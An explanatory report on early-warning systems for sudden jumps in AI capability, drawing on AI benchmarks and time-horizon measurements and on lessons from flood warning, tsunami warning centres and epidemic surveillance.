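# Lead time and warning signals for sudden jumps in AI capability

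## What counts as a jump and how much time a warning must give

A capability jump is a change in AI systems' abilities, or in the effects of those abilities, that comes much faster than the earlier trend led people to expect. Governments and companies want warning of such jumps because protective measures take time, and some take longer to put in place than the danger takes to arrive. An early-warning system for AI consists of quantities to monitor, levels that trigger an alarm, and responses to the alarm.

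Overall progress in AI has been fairly steady, but particular skills can improve suddenly, which makes warning harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers. Models' performance on this task leapt once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than improving gradually as the models grew. Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are and whether newer methods will make them easier to forecast.

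### How anyone knows what a model can do

Most evidence about AI capabilities comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that testers give to one model after another and score by the same rule. Once a model solves nearly every task, it has little room to improve its score. A high score also doesn't guarantee good performance on ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, not even the two with the best overall benchmark results, met the group's standard for an employee.

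Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) merges many benchmarks into one score per model, so that a trend can continue after models reach the top of any single benchmark. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of tests and the ability of test-takers together. Epoch AI scores Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in June 2024) at 130, GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) at about 162. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps its own version of the index, built largely on private benchmarks. Its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes about the group and its index.

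A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates time horizons by timing skilled people on software tasks and running models on the same tasks. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of around 110 minutes. The time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

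The tasks used to measure a time horizon are self-contained, a computer can usually score them, and the people METR timed had no prior context, like a new hire. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean, as people often assume, that a model can work unattended for two hours or do whatever a professional does in that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

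A sudden tenfold rise in a model's measured time horizon may come from the scale itself rather than from a jump in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

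### Four kinds of jump

People use "jump" for at least four different things, and a system that catches one kind can be blind to another.

A *step* occurs when one new model scores well above the trend. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build exploits (working attacks on software flaws), into a cyber version of its index. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached its score about seven months earlier than the trend since early 2025 predicted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months early. Any early signs of a step are mostly visible to the developer, whose staff can test an unfinished model before outsiders know it exists.

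An *acceleration* is a trend that becomes steeper and stays steeper. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI puts the rate for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year. An acceleration becomes visible in public data, but slowly. If growth switched from 6 points a year to 14 with no initial leap, the gap between the new trend and the old one would widen by 8 points a year. The uncertainty on a recent top score is about 3 points either way, so the gap would take four or five months to exceed the error on a single model.

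It is hard to date the start of an acceleration even in hindsight. In another analysis of the same index, which used models released up to December 2025, Epoch AI found a 90% speed-up and dated it to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. Growth in the time horizon also sped up, by 40%, but in October 2024. When Epoch AI compared four measures of progress, three showed an acceleration and one did not. The acceleration was probably real, but someone who relied only on the fourth measure would have missed it.

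In a *threshold crossing*, smooth progress passes a point at which the consequences change abruptly. Mythos Preview is also an example of this. It was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours. But *How good is Mythos?* points out that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the 32 stages in the best of its ten attempts.

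A model's success rate on a long attack can rise quickly after small gains at each stage, because the probabilities multiply. If an attack needs 32 stages in a row and a model manages each with a probability of 90%, it completes about 3% of its attempts (0.9 multiplied by itself 32 times). At 98% per stage, it completes 52%. These figures only illustrate the shape of the curve, since real stages differ in difficulty and are not independent. They do suggest that testers can see the underlying skill improve before a threshold crossing, even if they don't know the level at which it will start to matter. Testers miss this warning if they record only whether a model finished.

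One release was a step on the exploit benchmarks and a threshold crossing on the simulated network, so the kind of jump depends on the measure as well as the model.

The last kind is a *disclosure*, in which outsiders learn all at once of a capability that a company already had internally. AI companies commonly use a new model themselves before they release it. According to Anthropic figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic published this in September, so outsiders learned of half a year's change at once.

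A larger surprise followed in November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had unusual access to the company. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up coming from AI itself. METR would not have been surprised by any multiple between 1.3 and 3. The assessment substantially changed the forecasts of Lifland and his colleagues, who forecast AI professionally. Before it, the most bullish of them gave even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Afterwards, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

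Public test results may contain no earlier sign of what a company discloses. How early outsiders learn of it depends on what the company chooses or is required to report, and on what its auditors are allowed to publish. In this case, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could share its highest-level conclusions.

Those two disclosures concerned AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces the next AI systems. It gets special attention because it might lead to an intelligence explosion, a self-reinforcing acceleration in which AI improves AI and years of progress fit into months or less. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. Several things slow the loop: good ideas get harder to find, experiments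 need scarce computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. How fast the loop could run despite these limits has to be estimated separately.

An intelligence explosion would be awkward for warning purposes because it would combine a threshold, an acceleration and a disclosure. Chan and colleagues think that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold that would set one off, but that the newest systems are probably getting close. Crossing it would produce an acceleration inside a company, and everyone else would find out through disclosure.

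### The time account

Flood engineers worked out decades ago how to calculate warning time. In *Hydrologic Aspects of Flood Warning*, Dotson and Peters (1990) call the interval between the first rainfall and the start of flooding the maximum potential warning time, and add that nobody can have all of it. A town that sounded its siren when rain began would be predicting a flood every time it rained, so it has to wait until the rainfall or river level clearly indicates a flood. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-540*, a 1996 technical letter, subtracts this recognition time from the maximum potential warning time to get the actual warning time.

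The same subtraction works for AI. Let W be the time from the first observable precursor to the event. The detection delay runs from that precursor until someone can reliably tell that it is there. Then:

lead time = W − detection delay

margin = lead time − (time to confirm + time to decide + time to act)

The second line matters more than the first, but people tend to leave it out. Sorensen (2015), who studies emergency warnings, divides what happens after detection into three stages: deciding to warn, spreading the warning, and starting to protect people. Each stage uses up lead time, and if together they take longer than the lead time available, the margin is below zero and a correct warning comes too late.

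The numbers in this example are invented but not absurd. A model first shows a weak form of some dangerous skill in month 0, and the full skill arrives in month 12. Testers need 3 months to be sure of what they are seeing, which leaves a lead time of 9 months. A second team then takes 2 months to confirm the finding, and a government takes 1 month to decide and 9 months to secure the systems at risk. These steps take 12 months in total, so the margin is 9 − 12 = −3 months, and the work finishes in month 15, 3 months after the full skill arrives.

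The harm from that shortfall depends on the type of work. By month 12 the government has been acting for six of the nine months it needs. If it is patching hospitals one after another at a constant pace, two thirds of them are safe by then, but a new law that takes effect only at the end has not yet protected anyone.

Since the account is a subtraction, a month saved anywhere is worth the same. What differs is the price.

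| Term | Months | How to shorten it | What the saving costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | 3 | Test more often, or accept weaker evidence | Testers' time, or more false alarms |
| Confirm | 2 | Keep a second team ready, with access agreed | Salaries and a contract |
| Decide | 1 | Approve the response in advance | An argument now over which signal counts |
| Act | 9 | Do the slow parts before any alarm | Money spent even if no jump comes |

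Deciding is the easiest step to shorten because doing so requires no new research or construction. A pre-authorised action, which people approve in advance and carry out when a stated signal appears, can cut the month to almost nothing. Confirmation is the next easiest. A full time-horizon measurement takes METR at least one to two weeks, so two months of confirming would probably be spent mostly on arranging access and waiting for people. If the second team needs two weeks, the two changes together save about two and a half months and improve the margin from −3 to −0.5 months.

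The margin is still negative. The remaining time has to come out of the nine months of action, and moving one month of that work ahead of the alarm would bring the margin to +0.5 months. Action is the largest term and usually the hardest to shorten, though some of it is paperwork that somebody could do this year. Chan and colleagues similarly conclude that people must prepare for an intelligence explosion in advance and activate those preparations as evidence comes in, because legal and physical safeguards can take years to build.

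Flood warning supports this emphasis on the routine steps. *Quantifying the Benefit of a Flood Warning System* (Carsell, Pingel and Ford, 2004) attributes the gain from such a system to faster data collection, evaluation, notification and decisions, none of which changes the rainfall itself.

The detection delay is hard to shorten, and for AI it may be growing. In May 2026 METR warned on its public page that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and that a long time can pass between starting a measurement and publishing it. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had added in the title of METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". There is also a limit to how much the delay should be shortened, because forecasters who wait less will be wrong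 more often. The US Army Corps of Engineers describes observation time as a balance between waiting for enough information to judge the threat accurately and acting soon enough for the forecast to have value.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Any period that a warning system covers has one of four outcomes. A hit is an alarm followed by an event, a miss is an event without an alarm, and a false alarm is an alarm without an event. Most periods have the fourth outcome, with no alarm and no event. Precision is the share of alarms that are followed by an event, while the false-alarm rate is the share of periods without an event in which the system raises an alarm.

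Dotson and Peters used 29 years of records from a creek near Hastings, Nebraska, to count the correct and false alarms from a very simple hypothetical warning system. The system issues a warning for a downstream point whenever the flow at an upstream gauge passes 200 cubic feet per second. It would have warned of all 16 floods in the record and given 29 false alarms, so 16 of its 45 warnings would have been correct, a precision of 36%.

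Detecting a flood did not always help, either. Ten of the 16 warnings gave an hour or more, but in two cases the gauge passed its mark only after the flooding downstream had begun. A tally of hits would count those two as successes even though they gave no advance warning.

Raising the alarm level reduces false alarms, but fewer floods come with enough notice. At about 350 cubic feet per second, seven alarms in ten would have been true, but only 53% of the floods would have come with at least half an hour's notice, down from 69%. Dotson and Peters chose a tiny watershed to illustrate this trade-off and did not propose building the system. The same trade-off applies to any system with a single threshold, including one that monitors an AI benchmark.

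A detector's precision is lower when jumps are rarer. For example, a good detector might catch 90% of capability jumps and have a false-alarm rate of only 5%. Someone might consult it once a month, with a jump following in 20 of every 1,000 months, or roughly once in four years.

| | Jump follows | No jump follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alarm | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

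Only 18 of the 67 alarms are true, a precision of 27%. The precision is low because jumps are rare, not because the detector is faulty. There are 49 times as many quiet months as eventful ones, so even a small error rate on the quiet months produces more alarms than a high success rate on the eventful ones. If jumps were ten times rarer, about one alarm in thirty would be true. At the original frequency, with the same 18 hits, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.8% for half the alarms to be true.

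An alarm that is probably false can still be useful. In the table, an alarm raises the chance of a jump from 2% to 27%, which is a good reason to run a second test but a poor reason to shut down a data centre. Whether an alarm justifies an action depends on how much harm would come from acting on a false alarm and from ignoring a real one. With this detector, a response that is approved in advance and starts without a new decision will usually be a response to a false alarm. People should therefore approve in advance only actions whose consequences they could accept if the alarm were false.

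A lead time means little without a false-alarm rate, because anyone can get a longer lead by sounding the alarm earlier and more often. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) criticizes earlier work on warning signals in AI training for ignoring this. In the paper's experiments, researchers predicted when a capability would appear during repeated training runs of one set-up. The formation of a particular circuit inside the network gave a median lead of 975 training updates. The best rule based on the model's loss (its error during training) tracked the timing just as closely but gave a lead of only 50 updates, so almost all the warning time came from the choice of signal.

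The researchers also made 18 runs in which they prevented the capability from appearing, and the system raised no false alarms. That is encouraging, but 18 runs is a small sample. A system with a 15% chance of a false alarm in each run would still raise none in 18 runs about one time in twenty. At one check a month, that rate would mean nearly two false alarms a year.

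## How tsunami warnings gain time by measuring the cause

Most tsunamis start with an undersea earthquake. According to Bernard and Titov (2015), in *Evolution of tsunami warning systems and products*, earthquake waves travel more than ten times as fast as a tsunami. When a seismometer on a threatened coast detects the shaking, the tsunami therefore still has at least nine tenths of its travel time left. Warning centres gain most of their time by measuring the earthquake instead of waiting for the wave.

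The time gained depends on how far the tsunami has to travel. In the open ocean its speed is roughly the square root of the product of water depth and gravitational acceleration, so in 4,000 metres of water it travels at about 200 metres per second, or 700 kilometres an hour. Nine tenths of a six-hour crossing is more than five hours, but nine tenths of a twenty-minute crossing is only 18 minutes. If seismologists need three minutes to estimate the earthquake's size, 15 minutes are left for spreading the warning and getting uphill. Bernard and Titov call a tsunami local if coastal residents feel the earthquake and have only minutes, and distant if they feel nothing and have an hour or more.

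### Systems built after disasters

Governments have mostly built warning systems after a tsunami killed people. The United States opened its first centre in Honolulu in 1949, three years after waves from an Alaskan earthquake struck Hawaii. Waves from Chile crossed the Pacific in 1960, and in 1965 the countries around the ocean began to share a warning system. Its hub was the Honolulu centre, renamed the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center.

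Japan took much longer. A tsunami killed 22,000 people on its Sanriku coast in 1896, but the shaking had been so weak that researchers argued for years over whether an earthquake, a landslide or a volcano was responsible. They didn't settle on earthquakes until around 1910. The first instrumental system opened in Sendai in 1941, using a chart that forecasters had drawn from just four earlier tsunamis. The forecasters knew the chart was crude and chose to warn too often rather than miss a tsunami.

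When a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Sumatra on 26 December 2004, the Indian Ocean largely lacked the sensors and alert arrangements of the Pacific (Schmidt 2005, in *Natural Disasters*). The waves reached northern Sumatra within about half an hour, Thailand, Sri Lanka and eastern India in roughly two hours, the Maldives in a little over three and Somalia in about seven. More than 235,000 people died. Even a good system would have had little time to warn Sumatra, but nobody had the means to use the hours before the waves reached Sri Lanka and Somalia. By 2015 the region had a working system with eight deep-ocean buoys, part of a global network of about 60.

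### The chain in minutes

The largest recent test came on 29 July 2025, when a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula sent a tsunami across the Pacific. The Hawaii times below come from *PTWC Response as a US TWC*, a timeline by McCreery, the Pacific centre's director, and from *29 July 2025 M8.8 Kamchatka Earthquake and Tsunami* (2025), a review by the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, the UNESCO body that coordinates the Pacific system.

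| Time after the earthquake | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Centre estimates magnitude 8.0 and puts Hawaii on watch |
| 35 minutes | Wave peaks at 0.85 metres at the nearest deep-ocean buoy |
| 52 minutes | Centre raises the magnitude to 8.7 |
| 1 hour 18 minutes | Centre issues a tsunami warning for Hawaii |
| 1 hour 30 minutes | Scientists complete a forecast from three buoys |
| 5 hours 45 minutes | First waves reach Hawaii |
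| 9 hours 14 minutes | Centre downgrades the warning to an advisory |
| 19 hours 34 minutes | Centre cancels the advisory |

If the buoy reading counts as reliable detection, the detection delay was 35 minutes and the lead time was 5 hours 10 minutes. Confirming and deciding took another 43 minutes, which left almost four and a half hours to evacuate the coast.

The first magnitude estimate was far too low, since an earthquake of magnitude 8.8 releases about 16 times as much energy as one of 8.0. Early underestimates are very common for the largest earthquakes because sizing them takes a lot of data and modelling, according to *M8.8 Kamchatka Russia Earthquake and Tsunami* (2025), an explainer from GeoNet, New Zealand's earthquake monitoring service. New Zealand's emergency agency relied on the first estimate and announced 35 minutes after the earthquake that there was no tsunami threat,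 then reversed itself 46 minutes later. The mistake did little harm because the waves were still hours away.

About an hour after the earthquake, the National Tsunami Warning Center, which covers Alaska and the US West Coast, had a watch in place as far south as the Mexican border. An hour later it cancelled the alert for part of Alaska and raised the alert for the coast from British Columbia to Mexico to an advisory.

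The Pacific centre's bulletins took about four minutes on average to reach other countries, although Indonesia waited 27 minutes for the first. After receiving the bulletins, 62% of countries started to respond within half an hour. More than half had already acted on other information, mostly from their own seismometers.

Traffic slowed the evacuation in Honolulu. The city's own review, described in *Hawaiʻi Tsunami Panic* (Angarone, 2026), cites a preliminary state finding that 92% of the vehicle traffic was unnecessary. Many drivers were not in the evacuation zone, or could have walked to an upper floor of a tall building. The jam in the main zone had largely cleared by the time the first wave was due, and nobody died in the evacuation. In *New report lays out highs and lows of Honolulu tsunami response* (Hawaii Public Radio, 2026), a city official said the operation was frustrating but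 had succeeded. That seems fair, but the city had a long lead time of four and a half hours and needed much of it. With only one hour, the same traffic would have trapped people on the shore.

### False alarms and the buoys

A large earthquake may produce only a small tsunami, so a system that relies on seismometers warns too often. Bernard and Titov report that 75% of the Pacific system's evacuations before the buoys were false alarms, meaning that the tsunami caused no flooding. The warnings that led to evacuations therefore had a precision of 25%.

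One of those evacuations, in 1986, changed the warning system. The authorities evacuated Waikiki and sent state employees home, and traffic gridlocked inside the evacuation zone. The waves arrived when predicted but caused no flooding. Hawaii put the cost at about $41 million, and later estimated the average cost of a false alarm at $58.2 million in 1996 dollars. The public also lost trust in the warnings. In 1987 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the country's warning centres, began the research that led to flood forecasts from deep-ocean measurements.

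The instruments, known as DART buoys, use a recorder on the seabed to measure the pressure of the water above it. The recorder can detect a change in water height of about a millimetre at a depth of 5,000 metres. It sends its readings by sound to a buoy on the surface, which relays them by satellite. Coastal tide gauges are less useful because the shape of the harbour distorts the wave, and because the tsunami has already reached that coast by the time a gauge records it.

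*The NTHMP Tsunameter Network* (González, Bernard and colleagues) lists six earthquakes between 2000 and 2003 in which buoy data helped forecasters avoid a false alarm. In the last of them, in November 2003, US forecasters issued a warning for Alaska and withdrew it 65 minutes later, after a buoy had measured a wave of 2 centimetres. Bernard told the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2004) that the data had saved Hawaii an evacuation costing $60 million to $70 million, compared with about $10 million for developing and installing the buoys. His laboratory built the buoys, so he had a stake in the estimate, but unless it was several times too high, avoiding that one evacuation saved more than the buoys cost.

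It is less clear how much of the overall improvement came from the buoys. In three of the six cases, their data only supported a decision not to warn. Gerard Fryer, a geophysicist at the Pacific centre, told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that false alarms had become much rarer, but that first warnings were based purely on seismology and buoy data had not changed the decision in any recent event. Better seismology probably explains part of the improvement.

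Figures from the period since the buoys were introduced mostly measure forecast quality, so they can't be compared directly with the old 75%. Experimental forecasts for eight tsunamis between 2006 and 2010 agreed with tide gauges to within 80%, and NOAA credits accurate forecasts with preventing a false alarm in 2009. Some countries still received forecasts that were too high in 2025. The Pacific centre forecast waves of 1 to 3 metres for Costa Rica, which would have meant evacuations, but the country's own models showed no flooding and it issued only a maritime warning. The Solomon Islands reported that the same forecast range was a false alarm there.

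A lack of detailed data from a buoy can also mislead forecasters. The early buoys sent such data only if a wave passed a threshold, usually 3 centimetres. A tsunami concentrates its energy in a beam, so a buoy at the edge of the beam might measure a wave below the threshold while a destructive wave passed elsewhere. González and colleagues therefore wanted forecasters to be able to request data from any buoy, since a low reading is much better grounds for cancelling a warning than no reading.

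### Japan in 2011

Japan had the fastest tsunami warning system in the world when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (Japan Meteorological Agency, 2013) reviews how the system performed. The agency issued its first warning after three minutes, forecasting waves of 6 metres for Miyagi Prefecture and 3 metres for Iwate and Fukushima. The actual waves were far higher, and the tsunami left about 20,000 people dead or missing.

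The error came from the magnitude scale, which the agency used because it could give a result in three minutes. The scale was based on seismic waves with periods of up to about five seconds. Above magnitude 8, those waves hardly get any stronger, and the extra energy shows up in waves with much longer periods. The scale gave 7.9, which looked right because researchers had expected an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that area.

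The planned correction then failed. A more accurate calculation should have been ready after about 15 minutes, but the shaking had exceeded the range of most of the seismometers in Japan that it required. The agency had pressure gauges on the seabed farther offshore but no procedure for using them to update a warning. It raised the forecast only at 15:14, after a buoy about 10 kilometres offshore measured a rapid rise in sea level, and again at 15:30, to more than 10 metres for a long stretch of coast.

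Many people never received the updates. According to the South China Morning Post's *Lessons from Japan's 2011 tsunami help save lives in latest earthquake*, power cuts had silenced some of the warning equipment, and an official in the city of Iwaki, where around 460 residents died, recalled people who could not hear the broadcasts or who went back after the first wave. The agency had also announced early observations as low as 0.2 metres, which were accurate but may have misled some people into thinking the danger was small.

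In 2013 the agency changed its rules:

- It still warns within about three minutes, but if it suspects that it has underestimated the magnitude, it assumes the largest earthquake it considers possible in that area.
- In such cases the first warning describes the expected tsunami as "Huge" or "High" and gives no height in metres. Numbers follow after about 15 minutes.
- While a major warning is in force, the agency does not publish small wave measurements. It says only that it is observing.

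The agency also installed 80 seismometers that can record very strong shaking, and three deep-ocean buoys. Under the new rules, first warnings are more likely to be too high and less likely to be too low. The agency chose this because a second message may not get through, so the first has to be safe to rely on alone. When a magnitude 7.4 earthquake hit the same coast in November 2016, residents left well before the waves came, according to Fortune's *Here’s How Japan Just Avoided a Repeat of Its 2011 Tsunami Tragedy* (2016). Those waves were much smaller than in 2011, so the new rules remain untested against a tsunami on that scale.

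### Waves without the expected cause

About one tsunami in five is not caused by an earthquake, and warning systems built around seismometers handle these badly. In September 2018, waves reached the Indonesian city of Palu within minutes of an earthquake whose mainly sideways motion would not normally raise a large tsunami. Landslides probably contributed. That December, part of the Indonesian volcano Anak Krakatau slid into the sea, and the resulting waves killed hundreds of people on Java and Sumatra. There was no large earthquake beforehand to set off an alarm.

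Distance does not solve this problem. When a submarine volcano erupted near Tonga in January 2022, Japan had hours to prepare, but forecasters expected waves of less than 20 centimetres, arriving at about midnight. According to *Preliminary Observations and Impact in Japan of the Tsunami*, the first waves arrived at about 21:00, together with a jump in air pressure, and then grew. The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its warning only after a gauge had recorded 1.2 metres at 23:55, more than ten hours after the eruption. Nobody died, but forecasters lost almost eight hours of possible lead time because they were using the wrong model of the cause.

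### Leaving without an official message

On coasts that a tsunami could reach within minutes, officials can't count on warning everyone in time. The National Academies, reviewing the US system, concluded that these coasts need education and preparation as well as warnings. The Japan Meteorological Agency teaches people to decide to evacuate without waiting for word from the agency. Strong shaking is the alarm, and families can agree in advance to go uphill whenever they feel it.

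Most strong earthquakes produce no dangerous tsunami, so this alarm has low precision. That is tolerable because a false alarm only makes people walk up a hill and wait there for perhaps an hour, which is far less disruptive than closing down Honolulu.

Two tsunamis at Sanriku allow a rough comparison. In 1896 the shaking was weak, and 22,000 people died. In 1933 the shaking was violent, many residents ran for high ground, and about 3,000 people died. Bernard and Titov attribute the lower toll to the evacuation, but the waves also differed, and many people in 1933 must have remembered 1896. The rule's weakness is that people who follow it will stay put when the shaking is weak, as it was in 1896.

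Evidence on drills is weaker. Of 16 Pacific countries that described their preparations to the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, 88% hold tsunami exercises, and seven of the nine that reported on their 2025 evacuations said these had gone smoothly. But governments were assessing their own performance, and few of the evacuated places faced large waves. The Russian town of Severo-Kurilsk, close to the earthquake, is a stronger case for preparation in general. A tsunami devastated it in 1952. In 2025 its sirens sounded after about 20 minutes and 300 people left the port, but residents who already lived on higher ground needed no lead time. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2025) also points out that the town's original site would have flooded.

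### What AI warning can borrow

A benchmark score is like a tide gauge because it rises only after the capability has arrived. The resources and simpler skills that come before a capability are more like the earthquake, so measuring them could give earlier warning. But Japan could not use seismometers to warn of tsunamis until researchers had worked out what caused them, and the Tonga case shows that a long interval helps little if forecasters have the cause wrong. Anyone who monitors a precursor of an AI capability therefore needs evidence that it comes first, and another way to detect jumps that happen without it.

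The failure of 2011 has a close parallel in AI, because benchmarks are least reliable for the strongest models, just as seismometers were for the largest earthquakes. METR's warning about time horizons above 16 hours is an example. Japan's remedy would apply to AI too. When a model reaches the top of a test's range, its score is only a lower bound, so the first alert should be based on a worse case until testers have a better measurement. The risk is greatest when a score matches expectations, because nobody is inclined to check it.

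The practice of issuing a warning early and revising it also applies to AI warnings, provided that the first message is clearly provisional. New Zealand would have lost nothing in 2025 by announcing that it was still assessing the earthquake instead of ruling out a threat. Institutions also have to rehearse. An exercise would have revealed several problems in Honolulu before the evacuation: the emergency department had fewer than 20 positions, some of its staff were still learning the job, and state briefings interrupted the mayor's.

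Once seismologists have located an earthquake, they can calculate from the depth of the ocean when the wave will reach each coast. No such formula links an early sign in an AI model to the date of a dangerous capability, so any estimate of the lead time is uncertain. Japan can also prepare its warnings from a database of simulated tsunamis, because the physics of water does not change. AI developers do change their methods, so a relationship between precursor and capability that held for one generation of models may fail for the next.

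An AI alarm is also harder to end because it has no predicted arrival time. A tsunami forecaster can cancel a warning within hours, once the buoys show a harmless wave or the sea has calmed down. An AI alarm could stay open for months before anyone could call it false, so the people who raise it should write down in advance what evidence would make them withdraw it.

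## How epidemic surveillance measures and shortens delay

Epidemiologists usually work out when an outbreak began only weeks afterwards, by asking the first patients when they fell ill, whereas seismologists know within minutes when the earthquake behind a tsunami struck. The harm from an outbreak grows in the meantime, so public health agencies put much effort into measuring and shortening their delays.

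In *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016) dated the milestones of 347 outbreaks reported by the World Health Organization (WHO). The median time from the first known illness was 20 days to discovery, 32 to public communication, 36 to laboratory confirmation and 49 to a published WHO report. The detection delay therefore depends on whether detection means a first alarm (20 days) or a laboratory result (36 days).

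In the same data, the delay before discovery shrank by about 5.5% a year, but the delay before public communication shrank by only 2.5%. In Africa, slower notification offset part of the gain from faster detection. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* found that the median time to detection fell from 14 days in 2017 to 4 in 2019, while the median time to notification rose from 1 day to 4.

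### Where the signals come from

Many outbreaks are discovered because a clinician notices something odd, such as several patients with the same unusual fever. Laboratory results are more reliable but arrive about 16 days later, based on the medians above.

Media scanning looks for outbreaks in news and online messages. At ProMED, the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases, experts sift local news, observers' reports and official statements. HealthMap automates much of this work. *Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity* (Bahk, Scales and colleagues, 2015) compared the first official and first unofficial reports of 111 outbreaks in 2012. Unofficial sources were first in 70% of cases, and the median lead was 1.26 days. Earlier studies, covering 1996 to 2009, found leads of 16, 10 and 4 days.

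Bahk and colleagues think official reporting has caught up, which is plausible, but the studies did not all use the same official sources for comparison. The 16-day figure was a lead over the WHO's outbreak bulletin, whereas Bahk and colleagues counted any government website or Twitter account as an official source. They also found no unofficial report for 59 of the 170 official ones they started from, so an agency relying only on their media feeds would have missed about a third of those outbreaks.

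Wastewater offers a signal that doesn't depend on anyone seeing a doctor. People infected with the COVID-19 virus shed it in their stool, sometimes before they have symptoms, and laboratories can measure the virus in sewage. Studies have reported lead times of zero to three weeks.

### A lead depends on the comparison

Much of that spread comes from what researchers compared the sewage with. In spring 2020 a team tested sewage sludge from New Haven, Connecticut, every day for ten weeks. According to Johns Hopkins' *Measurement of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in Wastewater Tracks Community Infection Dynamics*, the sewage signal had three different leads:

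| Compared with | Lead of wastewater |
|---|---|
| Positive tests, by the date the result came back | 6 to 8 days |
| Hospital admissions | 1 to 4 days |
| Positive tests, by the date the patient gave the sample | 0 to 2 days |

Most of the longest lead was the time laboratories took to return patients' results, so New Haven could have gained that time by processing tests faster.

Bibby, Bivins and colleagues (2021), in *Making waves*, point out that many studies date a wastewater result to the day the sample was collected, although nobody can act on it until the laboratory has finished. They calculate that where people can get tested as soon as they have symptoms and receive the result within three days, wastewater could give anything from a four-day lead over ordinary testing to a six-day lag behind it. Wastewater has a larger advantage where tests are scarce or many infections cause no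 symptoms.

*Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median time from sample collection to data upload was 14 days in 2022 and 7 days in 2023 and 2024. With a 7-day delay, a five-day lead is gone before national officials see the data. Laboratories finished testing within two or three days, so a local health department with direct access to the results could have kept some of that lead.

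The lead also changes with the disease and the state of the epidemic, so a lead measured for one virus or in one year is a poor guide to another. *The Crucial Role of Laboratory Medicine* reports that in Ottawa and Hamilton, the wastewater signal led diagnoses by 5 to 10 days before mass vaccination and had no lead afterwards. In Marseille, *Long-Term Sewage Survey of SARS-CoV-2, Influenza A and Respiratory Syncytial Virus* found a lead of five days for COVID-19 and nine or ten for influenza. For respiratory syncytial virus, diagnoses rose before the sewage signal did.

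### Google Flu Trends

Official US figures on flu-like illness appear one to two weeks late. In 2009, Google's researchers reported that they could estimate the same figures immediately from search queries. Google Flu Trends, the service that provided these estimates, eventually covered 29 countries.

Google Flu Trends missed the first US wave of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic and, after Google had recalibrated it, put the peak of the 2012–13 season three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. *Using web search queries to monitor influenza-like illness* reports that it also overestimated that peak by more than 140%. Lazer and colleagues found in a 2014 paper in *Science* that its estimates had been too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011. A simple projection from the delayed official figures would have been more accurate.

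The method made such errors likely. *Survey data and human computation for improved flu tracking* explains that Google tested 50 million search terms to find those that best matched little more than 1,000 official data points. With so many candidates, some terms match by chance, and others match because people search for them in winter whether or not they have flu. News about flu can also prompt healthy people to search for it.

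Google discontinued the service in 2015. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* argues that its bad reputation is probably undeserved, since the best-known criticism followed one anomalous season. Lazer and colleagues themselves found that combining search data with the official figures worked better than using either alone. Google, however, had offered the search data as a stand-alone estimate, which was less accurate than old data.

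### Telling an outbreak from a bad day

Even a good signal fluctuates. Norway's wastewater pilot gave earlier warning of a wave in autumn 2022 than clinical data did, but *Evaluation of the pilot wastewater surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 in Norway* notes that staff could not tell at the time whether a weekly rise was a real increase or random variation.

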